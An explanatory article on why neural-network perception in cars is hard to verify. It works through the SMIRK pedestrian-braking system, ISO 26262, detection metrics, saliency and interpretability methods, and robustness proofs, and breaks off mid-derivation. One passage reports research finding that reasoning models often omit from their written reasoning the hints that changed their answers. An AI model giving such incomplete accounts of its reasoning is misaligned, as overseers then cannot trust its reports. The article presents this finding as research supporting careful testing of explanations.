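# Why deep neural networks in cars are hard to verify, and validating them by measured detection accuracy instead

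## What does it mean to verify or validate a neural network in a car?

A deep neural network is a function with many layers whose numerical weights are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Carmakers use such networks in a vehicle's perception component, the software that turns sensor data into statements such as "pedestrian at 40 m". Other software brakes or steers based on those statements, so an error in perception can injure someone. Long before carmakers used neural networks, the industry had procedures for showing that safety-related software works correctly. The most important of these, the international standard ISO 26262, was developed around code that people write and other people read. Engineers still disagree about how to apply it to a trained network, and one common answer is to measure how well the network detects things instead of examining its internals.

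### A network that triggers the brakes

Manufacturers publish little about the networks in production cars, so a research system is a better example. With *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released the code, images and complete safety documentation for SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

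When the radar detects an object ahead, a short program computes the time to collision, assuming the car and the object both keep their present motion. If the result is under four seconds (about 78 metres of road at 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed), the program passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a set of hand-written rules rejects absurd detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes, at full force, only if the detection passes both checks.

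The detector is an open-source network called YOLOv5s, with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights. Its input is a camera image of 752 by 480 pixels, stored as a long list of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The network outputs a set of rectangles, called boxes, each with a position, a size and a confidence score between 0 and 1. SMIRK treats a box as a pedestrian if its score is at least 0.448.

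Nobody chose the 7.5 million weights. The developers generated images for which they already had the correct box, since a simulator that draws a pedestrian can also output the pedestrian's exact position. Training then repeats one step many times:

- run a small batch of images (eight, for SMIRK) through the network
- compute a cost, a number that grows with the gap between the network's boxes and the correct ones
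- shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost

SMIRK's developers trained its neural network by running through their training images ten times, which produced a file of about 14 megabytes that contains no line defining a pedestrian.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score a detector, a tester needs a rule for when a box counts as right. The usual rule is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap, divided by the area the two cover together:

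$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap T)}{\text{area}(P \cup T)}$$

Suppose the true box *T* is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box *P* is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 4,000 square pixels, the two boxes together cover 6,000, and the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 20 pixels, the overlap is 3,000, the boxes together cover 7,000, and the IoU drops to 0.43. Borg and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, so the box with the 10-pixel shift would be a true positive and the box with the 20-pixel shift a false positive. A predicted box on an empty stretch of road overlaps no true box, so it is also a false positive.

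A miss, or false negative, is a real pedestrian whom the detector fails to report. In SMIRK's totals, the true positives and misses add up exactly to the number of images with a pedestrian, so a pedestrian with only a badly placed box seems to count as a miss too. True negatives can't be counted, because every image has endless places where the detector rightly drew no box, so testers report false positives per image.

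The counts below are for 158,066 test images in which the pedestrian or other object is within 80 metres. The image check is the second network, which rejects images unlike the training set.

| | True positives | False positives | Misses | Miss rate | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 151,976 | 330 | 210 | 0.14% | 0.21% |
| Detector plus image check | 149,214 | 23 | 2,972 | 1.95% | 0.015% |

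The miss rate here is misses divided by all real pedestrians. Borg and colleagues divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian, which gives slightly lower figures. Their limit for false positives was 0.1% per image. The detector alone would have exceeded it. Adding the image check brought the rate well under the limit but led to fourteen times as many misses. A miss can mean that the car hits someone, and a false positive can mean that it brakes hard for no reason, which the developers call ghost braking. But not every false positive counted here would have caused ghost braking. The image check rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had taken for a pedestrian, so the 23 remaining false positives all came from images of real pedestrians. They counted as false positives because the overlap fell short of 0.5, and braking could still have been correct.

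### Verification and validation

For a safety engineer, verification means producing objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements, the sense given in the entry *verification* in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. The evidence can come from methods other than testing. FAME's *Verification* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy for automated driving, lists reviews, walk-throughs, inspections, and analyses of how control and data flow through a program, as well as testing and simulation.

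Validation means checking whether the requirements were the right ones. One of SMIRK's requirements is that the detector miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Verification establishes whether the detector meets that limit, while validation establishes whether 7% is low enough and whether the list of requirements leaves anything out. SMIRK's list has an obvious but deliberate gap, because it covers only upright pedestrians. A detector could therefore pass verification on every requirement and never report a person lying on the road.

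Machine-learning engineers use the word "validation" more narrowly than safety engineers do. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of neural-network safety methods written largely by people in the German car industry, describes it as a simple performance test on a selected dataset. Safety validation usually means extensive testing of the finished product under real operating conditions. SMIRK mixes the two usages. Its 27,843 "validation" images were used to tune the confidence threshold, which was set at 0.448. Engineers from a company that had no part in building the network ran the independent test on a separate set called "verification data". The pedestrians in that set were a woman in business clothes, a child and a road worker, none of whom appeared in the training images. So when a machine-learning engineer reports that a network has passed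 validation, a safety engineer may assume much more testing than the speaker meant.

Direct verification is the narrower task of reasoning from a network's structure or training data to its behaviour on inputs nobody has tested. Ordinary code often permits this kind of reasoning. If a line of code cuts the engine above a certain temperature, a reviewer who reads it can tell what will happen at every higher temperature, tested or not. For a network, an example would be a mathematical proof that no small change to an image can make a bounding box disappear.

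### Robustness, operational design domain and safety case

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, use the standard engineering definition of robustness, the degree to which a component keeps working correctly under invalid inputs or stressful conditions. They distinguish it from reliability, the probability that a component works without failure for a given time in a specified environment. A camera network might be very reliable on clear afternoons but not robust to dusk. Similarly, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's heading on the taxiway from camera images, was 91.25% accurate on a set of bright images and 53.87% accurate on a set of dark ones.

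How much robustness a car function needs depends on its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it should work. SMIRK has a very narrow ODD, limited to single-lane asphalt roads in open countryside, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The detector must handle every situation within these limits, including pedestrians of any size, in any clothing and in any upright pose. Heavy snow is outside the ODD, so a failure in snow would not breach SMIRK's requirements, but someone would have to make sure the function is off when it snows.

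A safety case organizes this material into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 items of evidence, from the ODD description to the test logs. Each item supports a claim about the data, the training, the finished network or its place in the vehicle, and together these claims support the conclusion that the network is safe enough. Borg and colleagues remark that even SMIRK's minimal ODD produced a large safety case.

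### The V-model and the integrity levels

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Its part on software follows the V-model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, refining safety requirements into an architecture and the architecture into designs for single units of code. They then work up the right arm, testing each unit against its design, the combined units against the architecture, and the whole software against the safety requirements. An assessor can trace any piece of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

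SMIRK fits most of this pattern. Its top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers refined that into two requirements for the perception component, which must identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives a time to collision under four seconds and must reject false positives from input that does not resemble the training data. From these they derived numerical limits such as the 7%. On the right arm, the image counts test those limits, and simulated drives test the braking. In 25 drives with a pedestrian in the car's path, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in all but two. In one of those two, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second.

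The V model fits neural networks worst at its lowest level, where hand-written code has a unit design that describes what each routine should do. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that a network has a training set instead of that specification, and a set of examples is necessarily incomplete.

How strictly a manufacturer must carry out all these steps depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). Before development starts, a team lists the hazards and rates each one on three scales:

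- severity, from light injuries (S1) to life-threatening or fatal ones (S3)
- exposure, the likelihood of being in a situation where the hazard can do harm, from very low (E1) to high (E4)
- controllability, from easy for the driver to control (C1) to difficult or impossible (C3)

The top rating on all three scales gives ASIL D. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, and below A only ordinary quality management applies. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives examples that include unintended airbag deployment at level D, some types of unintended braking at C, and the failure of both rear lights at A.

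SMIRK's two hazards show why controllability belongs in the rating. Hitting a pedestrian the system missed is very likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake to prevent it. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The level assigned to a hazard passes to the safety goal that addresses it and to every requirement derived from that goal, and it determines which techniques the standard recommends. In an example from Salay and colleagues on error handling, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation at level C, meaning that a faulty system falls back to a reduced function. At level D it also highly recommends an independent parallel system.

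ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system's specification or performance is inadequate. For example, ISO 21448 applies when a detector misses a child against a low sun even though its hardware and software have no faults. Some cases fall partly under both standards, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside the camera. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, tailors both standards to AI components, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains.

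### The argument for measurement

The case for treating the network as a closed box and testing it from outside can be set out in seven steps:

1. Direct verification needs a structure that people can understand or training data that they know.
2. People cannot understand the structure of a deep network.
3. The training data and the training pipeline are closed to those who must judge the network.
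4. So direct verification is unavailable.
5. Engineers can write safety requirements as limits on detection performance.
6. Testers can measure detection performance with enough confidence on representative data.
7. So engineers should validate the network by measurement.

Step 1 leaves two routes open, so step 4 follows only if both are blocked. Assessors could still verify the network directly if they could read its structure, or if they had the data and could learn enough from it. People use "black box" for both obstacles, which tends to hide the difference between them. Houben and colleagues note that the phrase often refers to a network whose inner workings nobody fully understands, but they reserve it for a network that outsiders can only query, without access to its architecture or weights. Owners restrict access for proprietary, privacy or security reasons. Anyone can download SMIRK's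 weights and training images, so it is a black box only in the sense of being hard to understand.

Versions of these steps are common in the literature. Salay and colleagues call non-transparency an obstacle to safety assurance because it makes it harder for an assessor to be confident that the network works as intended. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) comes close to step 4 when it flatly states that conventional methods of formal verification do not work on driving-perception networks. SMIRK's numerical limits and image counts are a worked example of steps 5 and 6. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* goes further and uses measurements of the network to assess the whole system. The method is to count how often the network confuses one state of the world with another on a representative dataset, convert the counts to probabilities,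 and use those in place of the network in a model of the whole system. Analyzing that model gives a figure for the system's safety without examining the inside of the network.

In step 7, "validate" means comparing a measured miss rate with a stated limit, which a safety engineer would call verification by testing. It is also validation only if the limit is the right one for real traffic. So the claim in step 5 has to be that engineers can state a limit and that a system that stays within it is safe enough.

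## Why can a trained network not be checked the way source code is?

Step 2 of the argument is that people cannot understand the structure of a deep network. This seems obvious for a file of 7.5 million numbers, but it is harder to say exactly what someone reading the file would fail to understand. SMIRK allows a useful comparison because it contains both a short radar program, written as source code, that computes the time to collision and a trained network that detects pedestrians.

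### What a code reviewer relies on

The radar program divides the distance to an object by the speed at which the gap is closing and compares the result with the four-second threshold. A reviewer would check that the speed is in metres per second rather than km/h, that the program handles a zero or negative divisor, which occurs when the gap isn't closing, and that the threshold matches the requirement. The reviewer's conclusions hold for every distance and speed, including combinations nobody will try on a test track.

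The reviewer can do this because a specification defines the right result and because the calculation is in one small unit with a single function. The V-model also lets an assessor trace the four-second threshold back to a requirement, and from there to the hazard of hitting a pedestrian.

ISO 26262 depends heavily on this kind of work. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) summarizes the standard's approach to software as the principle that enough rigour in development reduces the risk from software failure to an acceptable level. This principle doesn't focus on measuring how often the software fails, so a measured miss rate is a different kind of evidence from the kind on which the software part of the standard was based.

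### "Pedestrian" has no complete definition

Unlike time to collision, "pedestrian" has no formula, and Salay and Czarnecki show why it is hard to write one. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, so this description is a sufficient condition. It isn't a necessary one, because it excludes people who use a wheelchair, have one arm, or have their head hidden behind a sign. Being less than eight feet tall is close to a necessary condition, but many other things are that short. The network has to classify everything that meets the second condition but not the first.

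Describing a pedestrian more carefully doesn't help much, because "leg", "torso" and "head" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

The training set used in place of a definition covers only the images it contains, while a specification can cover infinitely many inputs. Salay and colleagues add that training can't count as verification, because it makes the network correct by construction on the training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. A low loss at the end of training shows that the training procedure worked, but not that the training set included wheelchairs, for example.

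Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, who work at the car-parts supplier Denso, suggest in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Developers would deliberately specify both sets instead of following the usual practice of splitting one collection of images in two. They would also record the model structure, the initial weights and the random seeds so that someone else could repeat the training. An assessor could then confirm that the training images included people in wheelchairs, but not that the network had learned to detect them.

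Developers can also write a partial specification, meaning a rule that every correct detector must obey even though it doesn't fully define the task. For example, if the whole picture moves one pixel to the right, the boxes should move one pixel to the right as well. Salay and Czarnecki write rules of this kind as

$$F(g(I)) = g'(F(I))$$

where *I* is the image, *F* is the network, *g* is the change to the image, and *g′* is the change that should follow in the output. For a classifier that only answers yes or no, *g′* leaves the answer as it was. Such a rule covers infinitely many images, which no training set does, and developers can build it into the training or check it afterwards. But a detector that never reports anyone obeys the one-pixel rule perfectly. Partial specifications can exclude particular faults while leaving most of "detect pedestrians" unspecified.

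Salay and Czarnecki would also make developers justify using a network. If engineers can completely specify a requirement, they should write an ordinary program for it. They can do this for "detect obstacles within 10 metres", because radar or lidar with conventional signal processing can do the job, but not for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". A car that brakes for all obstacles would not need to recognize pedestrians, since every pedestrian is an obstacle, but it would also brake for things it could safely ignore. SMIRK already has a radar that detects objects, but it needs the network because its top requirement is to brake only for pedestrians.

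### The weights contain no units to inspect

Even with a perfect definition of "pedestrian", a reviewer wouldn't know where in the network to look. The radar program compares the time to collision with four seconds in one identifiable place. If SMIRK's detector has anything equivalent to a check for a head, it probably involves thousands of weights that also contribute to other checks.

The detector's 191 layers tell a reviewer little about what it does, because SMIRK's developers could have trained almost the same layers to find cats. Salay and colleagues compare a network's layers to a generic execution machine, because the training is what implements the function. This also limits testing. A tester can run one routine of an ordinary program by itself, but the Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* points out that this is hard to do with part of a network.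 Testers mostly feed in whole images and look at the output.

Updates to a network are also harder to check than updates to source code. When a programmer fixes a bug in the radar program, a reviewer can read the changed lines and repeat the tests that they affect. Fixing a network usually means training it again with more images. Training ends at one of many optima, which are settings of the weights from which no small change lowers the training error. Salay and colleagues note that networks at different optima can differ greatly in structure even if they behave alike, and that the same training set can produce different networks on different runs. An assessor might spend a year working out what one group of weights does and have to start again after the next update.

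### How much of ISO 26262 still works

Salay and colleagues made an early systematic attempt to find out how much of the standard applies to machine learning. They begin with four traits of machine learning that matter for safety: non-transparency, dependence on training examples, instability under retraining, and an error rate. By the last they mean that a model will sometimes fail, and that how often can only be estimated statistically. They also warn that even a representative training set may contain too few of the rare situations that matter most for safety.

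They then went through the 75 software techniques in the standard. Of these, 34 apply to single units and cover how engineers describe a unit's design, write the code, review it and test it. Salay and colleagues sorted them into three groups, assuming that engineers use machine learning only inside single units and connect those units with ordinary code.

| Group | What it means for a network | Examples |
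|---|---|---|
| Usable | The technique works unchanged, usually because it ignores how the unit is built | Testing boundary values, guessing likely errors |
| Adaptable | The purpose carries over, but the method has to change | Walk-throughs |
| Inapplicable | The technique only makes sense for program code | Never using one variable name for two things |

About 40% of the techniques, or roughly 14 of the 34, turned out to be inapplicable. Some of these matter little because they target mistakes a network cannot contain, such as confused variable names. Losing the ordinary walk-through matters more, because it is one of the ways people find mistakes that nobody thought to test for. Engineers can still use some techniques that involve looking inside the unit, such as injecting faults into a network by cutting connections or randomly changing weights.

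*Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) looks at what this means for ASIL D, the strictest integrity level. The standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 techniques at that level, and seven of the 27 need adapting. The researchers asked two experts in functional safety how to adapt them. The experts suggested applying inspection to the training tools and the design of the architecture. They saw little point in checking a network for full branch coverage, which in ordinary code means that the tests exercise every if-then branch. They thought it more useful to check how much the output changes when the input is slightly disturbed.

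Two interviews, of 48 and 30 minutes, are not much evidence. The interviewees' advice on inspection is still revealing because they suggested reviewing the training process instead of the network itself, although even a flawless process can produce a detector that misses people in wheelchairs.

Salay and Czarnecki later calculated what share of the standard's methods remains applicable. They separate testing from verification, which they define as reviews and analyses of the design and code. For each integrity level, they gave a method two points if the standard highly recommends it and one point if it recommends it. They then divided the total points of the methods that remain applicable by the total points of all the methods, and averaged the result over the four levels.

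| | Share of verification methods left | Share of testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people can't interpret the software | 0.26 | 0.97 |

In the second row, opacity removes three quarters of the verification methods and almost none of the testing methods, which favors measuring a network over reading it. But the testing score of 0.97 assumes that a specification exists, and without one about half of the testing methods are lost too. A pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a structure that people can read, and Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination. The scores count methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, and not the faults that each method would catch.

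### What end-to-end driving removes

So far, the network has been one part of a larger system whose other parts people can read. An end-to-end network replaces more of that system, turning camera images directly into steering or a planned path. The chip maker Nvidia, for example, trained a network to steer from raw images without separate software for detecting lanes or planning a path. Salay and colleagues had this experiment in mind when they recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage the end-to-end approach. The standard assumes a stable hierarchy of components, but any such hierarchy in an end-to-end network emerges during training and can change when the network is retrained. They also warned that in some cases an end-to-end network needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture.

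Since then, the industry has moved towards end-to-end driving anyway. Version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software reached customers in 2024. In the release notes, Tesla described a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The driver still had to supervise it. The difficulty of checking such networks therefore now affects customers' cars as well as research prototypes, although outsiders can't tell from Tesla's description how the network is organized internally.

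Some designs keep part of the old structure. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a single trained network that tracks objects, maps the road, predicts how other road users will move and plans a path. An assessor can compare its tracked objects with the real ones, much as with SMIRK. However, the planning stage also receives learned internal features that no person has defined, so the path might be affected by a pedestrian missing from the list of tracked objects, or unaffected by one on it.

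This makes both measurement and code review harder. SMIRK's limit of 7% misses is meaningful because the detector reports pedestrians and a separate program acts on the reports. A network that outputs only a steering angle doesn't report pedestrians, so testers can't count how many it misses. They can measure how the whole car behaves, but they can't apply step 5 of the argument, which states safety requirements as limits on detection performance.

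### What engineers told the SMILE project

SMILE was a Swedish research project involving Volvo's car and truck makers, two engineering firms and the research institute RISE. It held six workshops with industry experts, and Borg and colleagues reported the results in 2018. The workshops' example was a camera that detects animals on the road. Participants wanted it to avoid both misses and false alarms in dusk, rain and glare, and they called this robustness. The word has a technical definition, but participants often used it to mean "something you can trust". They also couldn't settle what ISO 26262's requirement for complete test coverage would mean for a network.

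In the summer of 2017 the project surveyed 49 practitioners about seven challenges in verifying and validating machine learning for safety-critical systems. Robustness ranked highest, with 29 of the 49 (59.2%) rating it extremely important, or 69% of the 42 who rated it.

Another result is more relevant to step 2. Respondents who rated transparency as important also tended to rate "state-space explosion" as important, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. State-space explosion means there are far too many possible inputs to test. Even if SMIRK's camera produced only greyscale images with 256 shades, the number of possible images would have about 870,000 digits.

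It makes sense that the two worries go together. Engineers don't need to test ordinary code on every input, because they can read the program and see that it treats whole ranges of inputs alike. If they could test every input, they wouldn't need to read the program. With a neural network, they can do neither. One automotive researcher made a similar point in the survey's comments, writing that the size of the state space impedes rigid testing while the lack of transparency limits analysis.

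But part of the 0.91 correlation could reflect how well respondents understood the terms. Those who knew more about machine learning tended to give higher ratings to both transparency (a correlation of 0.61) and state-space explosion (0.54). Eleven people did not rate transparency, and twelve did not rate state-space explosion.

The respondents were also a convenience sample, recruited through the project's contacts and LinkedIn groups. Only 20 of the 49 worked mainly in the car industry, and none considered themselves an expert in machine learning. The survey shows what a group of interested engineers worried about in 2017, but not how common those worries were in the industry.

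### Saliency maps

Researchers have developed many methods for explaining what a network does, and if these worked well enough, step 2 would be false. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish introspective explanations, which describe the process that actually produced the output, from justifications, which describe how a person might defend the same output. Justifications are often easier to follow, but they might have nothing to do with what the network did, so only introspective explanations can support a safety case.

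The most familiar method is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. One way to make a saliency map is to cover a small patch of the image, run the network again, record how much the output changes, and repeat this across the whole image. Other, faster methods work backwards from the output through the layers.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes applying a method called VisualBackProp to a network that controls a steering wheel. The method highlighted lane markings, road edges and parked cars. This is reassuring, since a network could in principle have learned to steer by something irrelevant, such as the skyline.

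Nvidia's researchers also tested whether the highlighted areas affected the steering. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017) shifted those areas sideways and left the rest of the image in place. The steering angle changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. This is good evidence that the maps found the parts of these images that affected the steering. It doesn't show what the network identified those parts as. A similar map for a pedestrian detector could highlight a person whom the detector had classified as a lamp post.

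Other saliency methods have done worse in tests. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal, because randomizing the weights erases that learning. Some methods passed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the researchers randomized the upper layers. Those maps looked convincing largely because they traced the edges of objects in the picture, which they would do for almost any network.

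Mohseni and colleagues cite this work when they conclude that nobody has yet proven explanation methods complete enough to provide the traceability that ISO 26262 requires. They add that designers use the methods mainly to improve networks and training rather than to support a safety assessment. Kuwajima and colleagues give an example of that use. If a network's answer counts as wrong but the map highlights exactly what a person would look at, the image's label may be wrong.

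### Concepts and plausibility checks

Saliency maps highlight pixels, while concept-based methods try to describe a network's decisions in words that people already use. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first scores a list of human concepts, and a final stage makes the decision from those scores. For a pedestrian, the concepts might be "head", "legs" and "upright". An engineer could then trace a missed pedestrian to a low score for "legs", perhaps because a parked car hid them.

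*Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) considers these models promising for cars but notes that they depend on the concepts being present and recognizable in the image, and that they can lose details the original network would have used. The grounding problem also remains. The final stage may be easy to read, but the part that decides whether there is a leg in the picture is still a network that learned from examples, so an engineer who wants to verify that the model recognizes pedestrians has to verify that it recognizes legs.

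A more modest approach is a plausibility check, which compares the network's output with what people know about the world, such as the fact that pedestrians don't float, while the car is driving. SMIRK's hand-written rules are a simple version. Keser's paper, a plan for doctoral research that reports no results, points out that any checker that runs only when the network reports an object can catch false positives but not missed objects.

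SMIRK's image check has the same limit. It runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it couldn't have recovered any of the detector's 210 misses. Keser proposes to deal with misses by building the check into the detector, and later by comparing views from several vehicles. The second idea could work because another vehicle may detect a pedestrian whom the first one missed. But it only adds another source of information, so the network remains opaque.

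### Tracing the computation and asking for reasons

Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious and tries to work out the computation inside a network, roughly as an engineer might reconstruct a program from its machine code. Its best-known results concern language models, not driving. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable substitute for parts of a model made by Anthropic. They used it to trace which internal features led to an answer, and tested the traces by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as predicted. The traces gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

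This work comes closer than a saliency map to an introspective explanation, because the researchers intervene in the computation and check the result. But a safety assessor would need the method to work in far more than a quarter of the attempted cases. Each trace also covers only one prompt, and the substitute model doesn't match the original exactly. A driving network may be easier or harder to trace than a language model, so success with one wouldn't show that the method works on the other.

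A network could also describe its own reasons. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a driving model that produces a short written explanation along with a planned path, such as slowing down because someone is stepping into the road. Its developers trained it further to make the explanations match the driving better, and reported a 37% gain in agreement. Checking for agreement is useful because a car that reports it will stop and then accelerates has an obvious fault. But agreement isn't enough to make an explanation a true account of how the network chose the action, since a good justification would also match the action every time.

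Experiments on language models suggest this worry is realistic. When Lindsey and colleagues asked their model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. But their trace showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested written reasoning on a larger scale. They put hints about the answer into questions and examined the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These were language models answering test questions, so the percentages don't transfer to cars. But the results show that a fluent explanation of a decision can leave out what caused it, so a driving model's developers would have to run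 a similar test before relying on its explanations in a safety case.

### Finding faults and ruling them out

Explanations can still reveal faults that counting errors would not. Suppose a detector performs well in tests because most of the pedestrians in the test images are on zebra crossings, and the network has partly learned to look for the stripes. A saliency map that kept highlighting the stripes would reveal the problem before the detector had to find someone crossing an unmarked road. Salay and Czarnecki propose a rule for this purpose, which would require developers to check why a test passed or failed as well as the result. That would improve on treating the network as a closed box, even if the maps are sometimes misleading, because engineers can confirm a suspicion by testing more images without stripes.

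Ruling out faults is much harder. A saliency map or a trace explains one output for one image. An engineer who spent ten seconds on a map for each of SMIRK's 158,066 test images would need about eleven working weeks, and would learn only about images the network had already been tested on. To verify the network directly on other images, an engineer would need an explanation that describes the whole network accurately and is simple enough for a person to follow. Salay and Czarnecki mention attempts to extract a decision tree or a set of rules from a network, but these only approximate the network, so a reviewer could find no fault in them while the network still made mistakes where it differs from them.

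So step 2 is too strong. People can learn quite a lot about how a network reached a particular decision, and this will probably improve. But they can't currently read a pedestrian detector well enough to rule out a serious fault on an image that nobody has tried. This weaker claim is enough to support the argument for measurement.

This problem also doesn't apply to all machine learning in cars. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues describe a safety case for a chassis control system and emphasize that choosing an inherently explainable learning method supported it. Engineers working on camera images rarely have that choice, because methods that are easy to understand have trouble with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

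Step 1 has a separate weakness, because it assumes that a network can be verified directly through its structure only if people can understand that structure. A program can calculate with a weight even if nobody knows what the weight means. With a technique called bound propagation, it can take a range of possible values for every pixel, push those ranges through the layers, and calculate limits that the output can't exceed.

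## What can mathematical proof establish about a network's robustness?

A program can verify a network directly from its structure even if nobody understands the weights, because it only has to calculate with them. The open questions are how large a network such programs can handle and whether the properties they prove are useful to know about a car.

### Local robustness

Most proofs about networks concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't spoil the output. Let *N* be the network, *x* an image written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, ε a small number, and *P* the property that the output must keep. Then *N* is locally robust at *x* if, for every image *x′*,

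$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; N(x') \text{ has property } P$$

The left-hand side means that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Researchers call the set of all such images the ε-ball around *x*. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses this definition for image classifiers, where *P* is the condition that the class with the highest score stays the same. For a pedestrian detector, *P* might be the condition that at least one box still overlaps the true box with an IoU of 0.5 or more.

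With 256 shades per pixel, an ε of 1/255 lets each pixel become one shade lighter or darker. Even in greyscale, the number of images in the ball around a single SMIRK image would then have about 172,000 digits, and a person could hardly tell any of them from the original. Researchers became interested in such small changes because an attacker can compute one that makes a network misclassify an image.

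A proof of local robustness covers every image in the ball, so it counts as direct verification. But all those images are near copies of one tested image. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that designers want to know about every relevant image and usually check only the balls around a test set, which guarantees nothing about the balls around other images. The gaps between these balls are wide. In MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, even the two most similar test images differ at some pixel by a third of the range from black to white, and ε is typically much smaller than that. A new image would almost certainly fall outside every ball that had been checked.

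### Bounding a very small network

In many networks, the non-linear function that each layer applies to its weighted sums is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

If a network consisted only of weighted sums, a program could calculate its largest possible output directly. The ReLU units make this hard, and two of them are enough to show why. Take the network

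$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

with *x* anywhere between −1 and 1, and suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest kind of bound propagation pushes intervals through the network:

- *x* lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(*x*) lies in [0, 1]
- −*x* also lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(−*x*) lies in [0, 1]
- *y* is the sum of the two, so it lies in [0, 2]

The true range is [0, 1], because *y* is the absolute value of *x*. The interval calculation gives a wider range because it allows both units to reach 1 at once, but ReLU(−*x*) is 0 when ReLU(*x*) is 1. The program therefore fails to prove that *y* stays below 1.5, even though *y* never exceeds 1. The calculated range can be too wide but never too narrow, so a range within the limit is a proof, while a range that extends past it is inconclusive.

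One remedy is to split the problem at *x* = 0. When *x* is between 0 and 1, −*x* is never positive, so ReLU(−*x*) is 0 and *y* lies in [0, 1]. When *x* is between −1 and 0, ReLU(*x*) is 0 and *y* again lies in [0, 1]. The combined range is exactly [0, 1], which proves the requirement. In this method, called branch and bound, the program calculates bounds, sets aside any part of the problem that they settle, splits the remaining parts and repeats the process.

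Another remedy is to use better bounds. A family of methods called CROWN replaces each ReLU with one straight line that is never below it and another that is never above it. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

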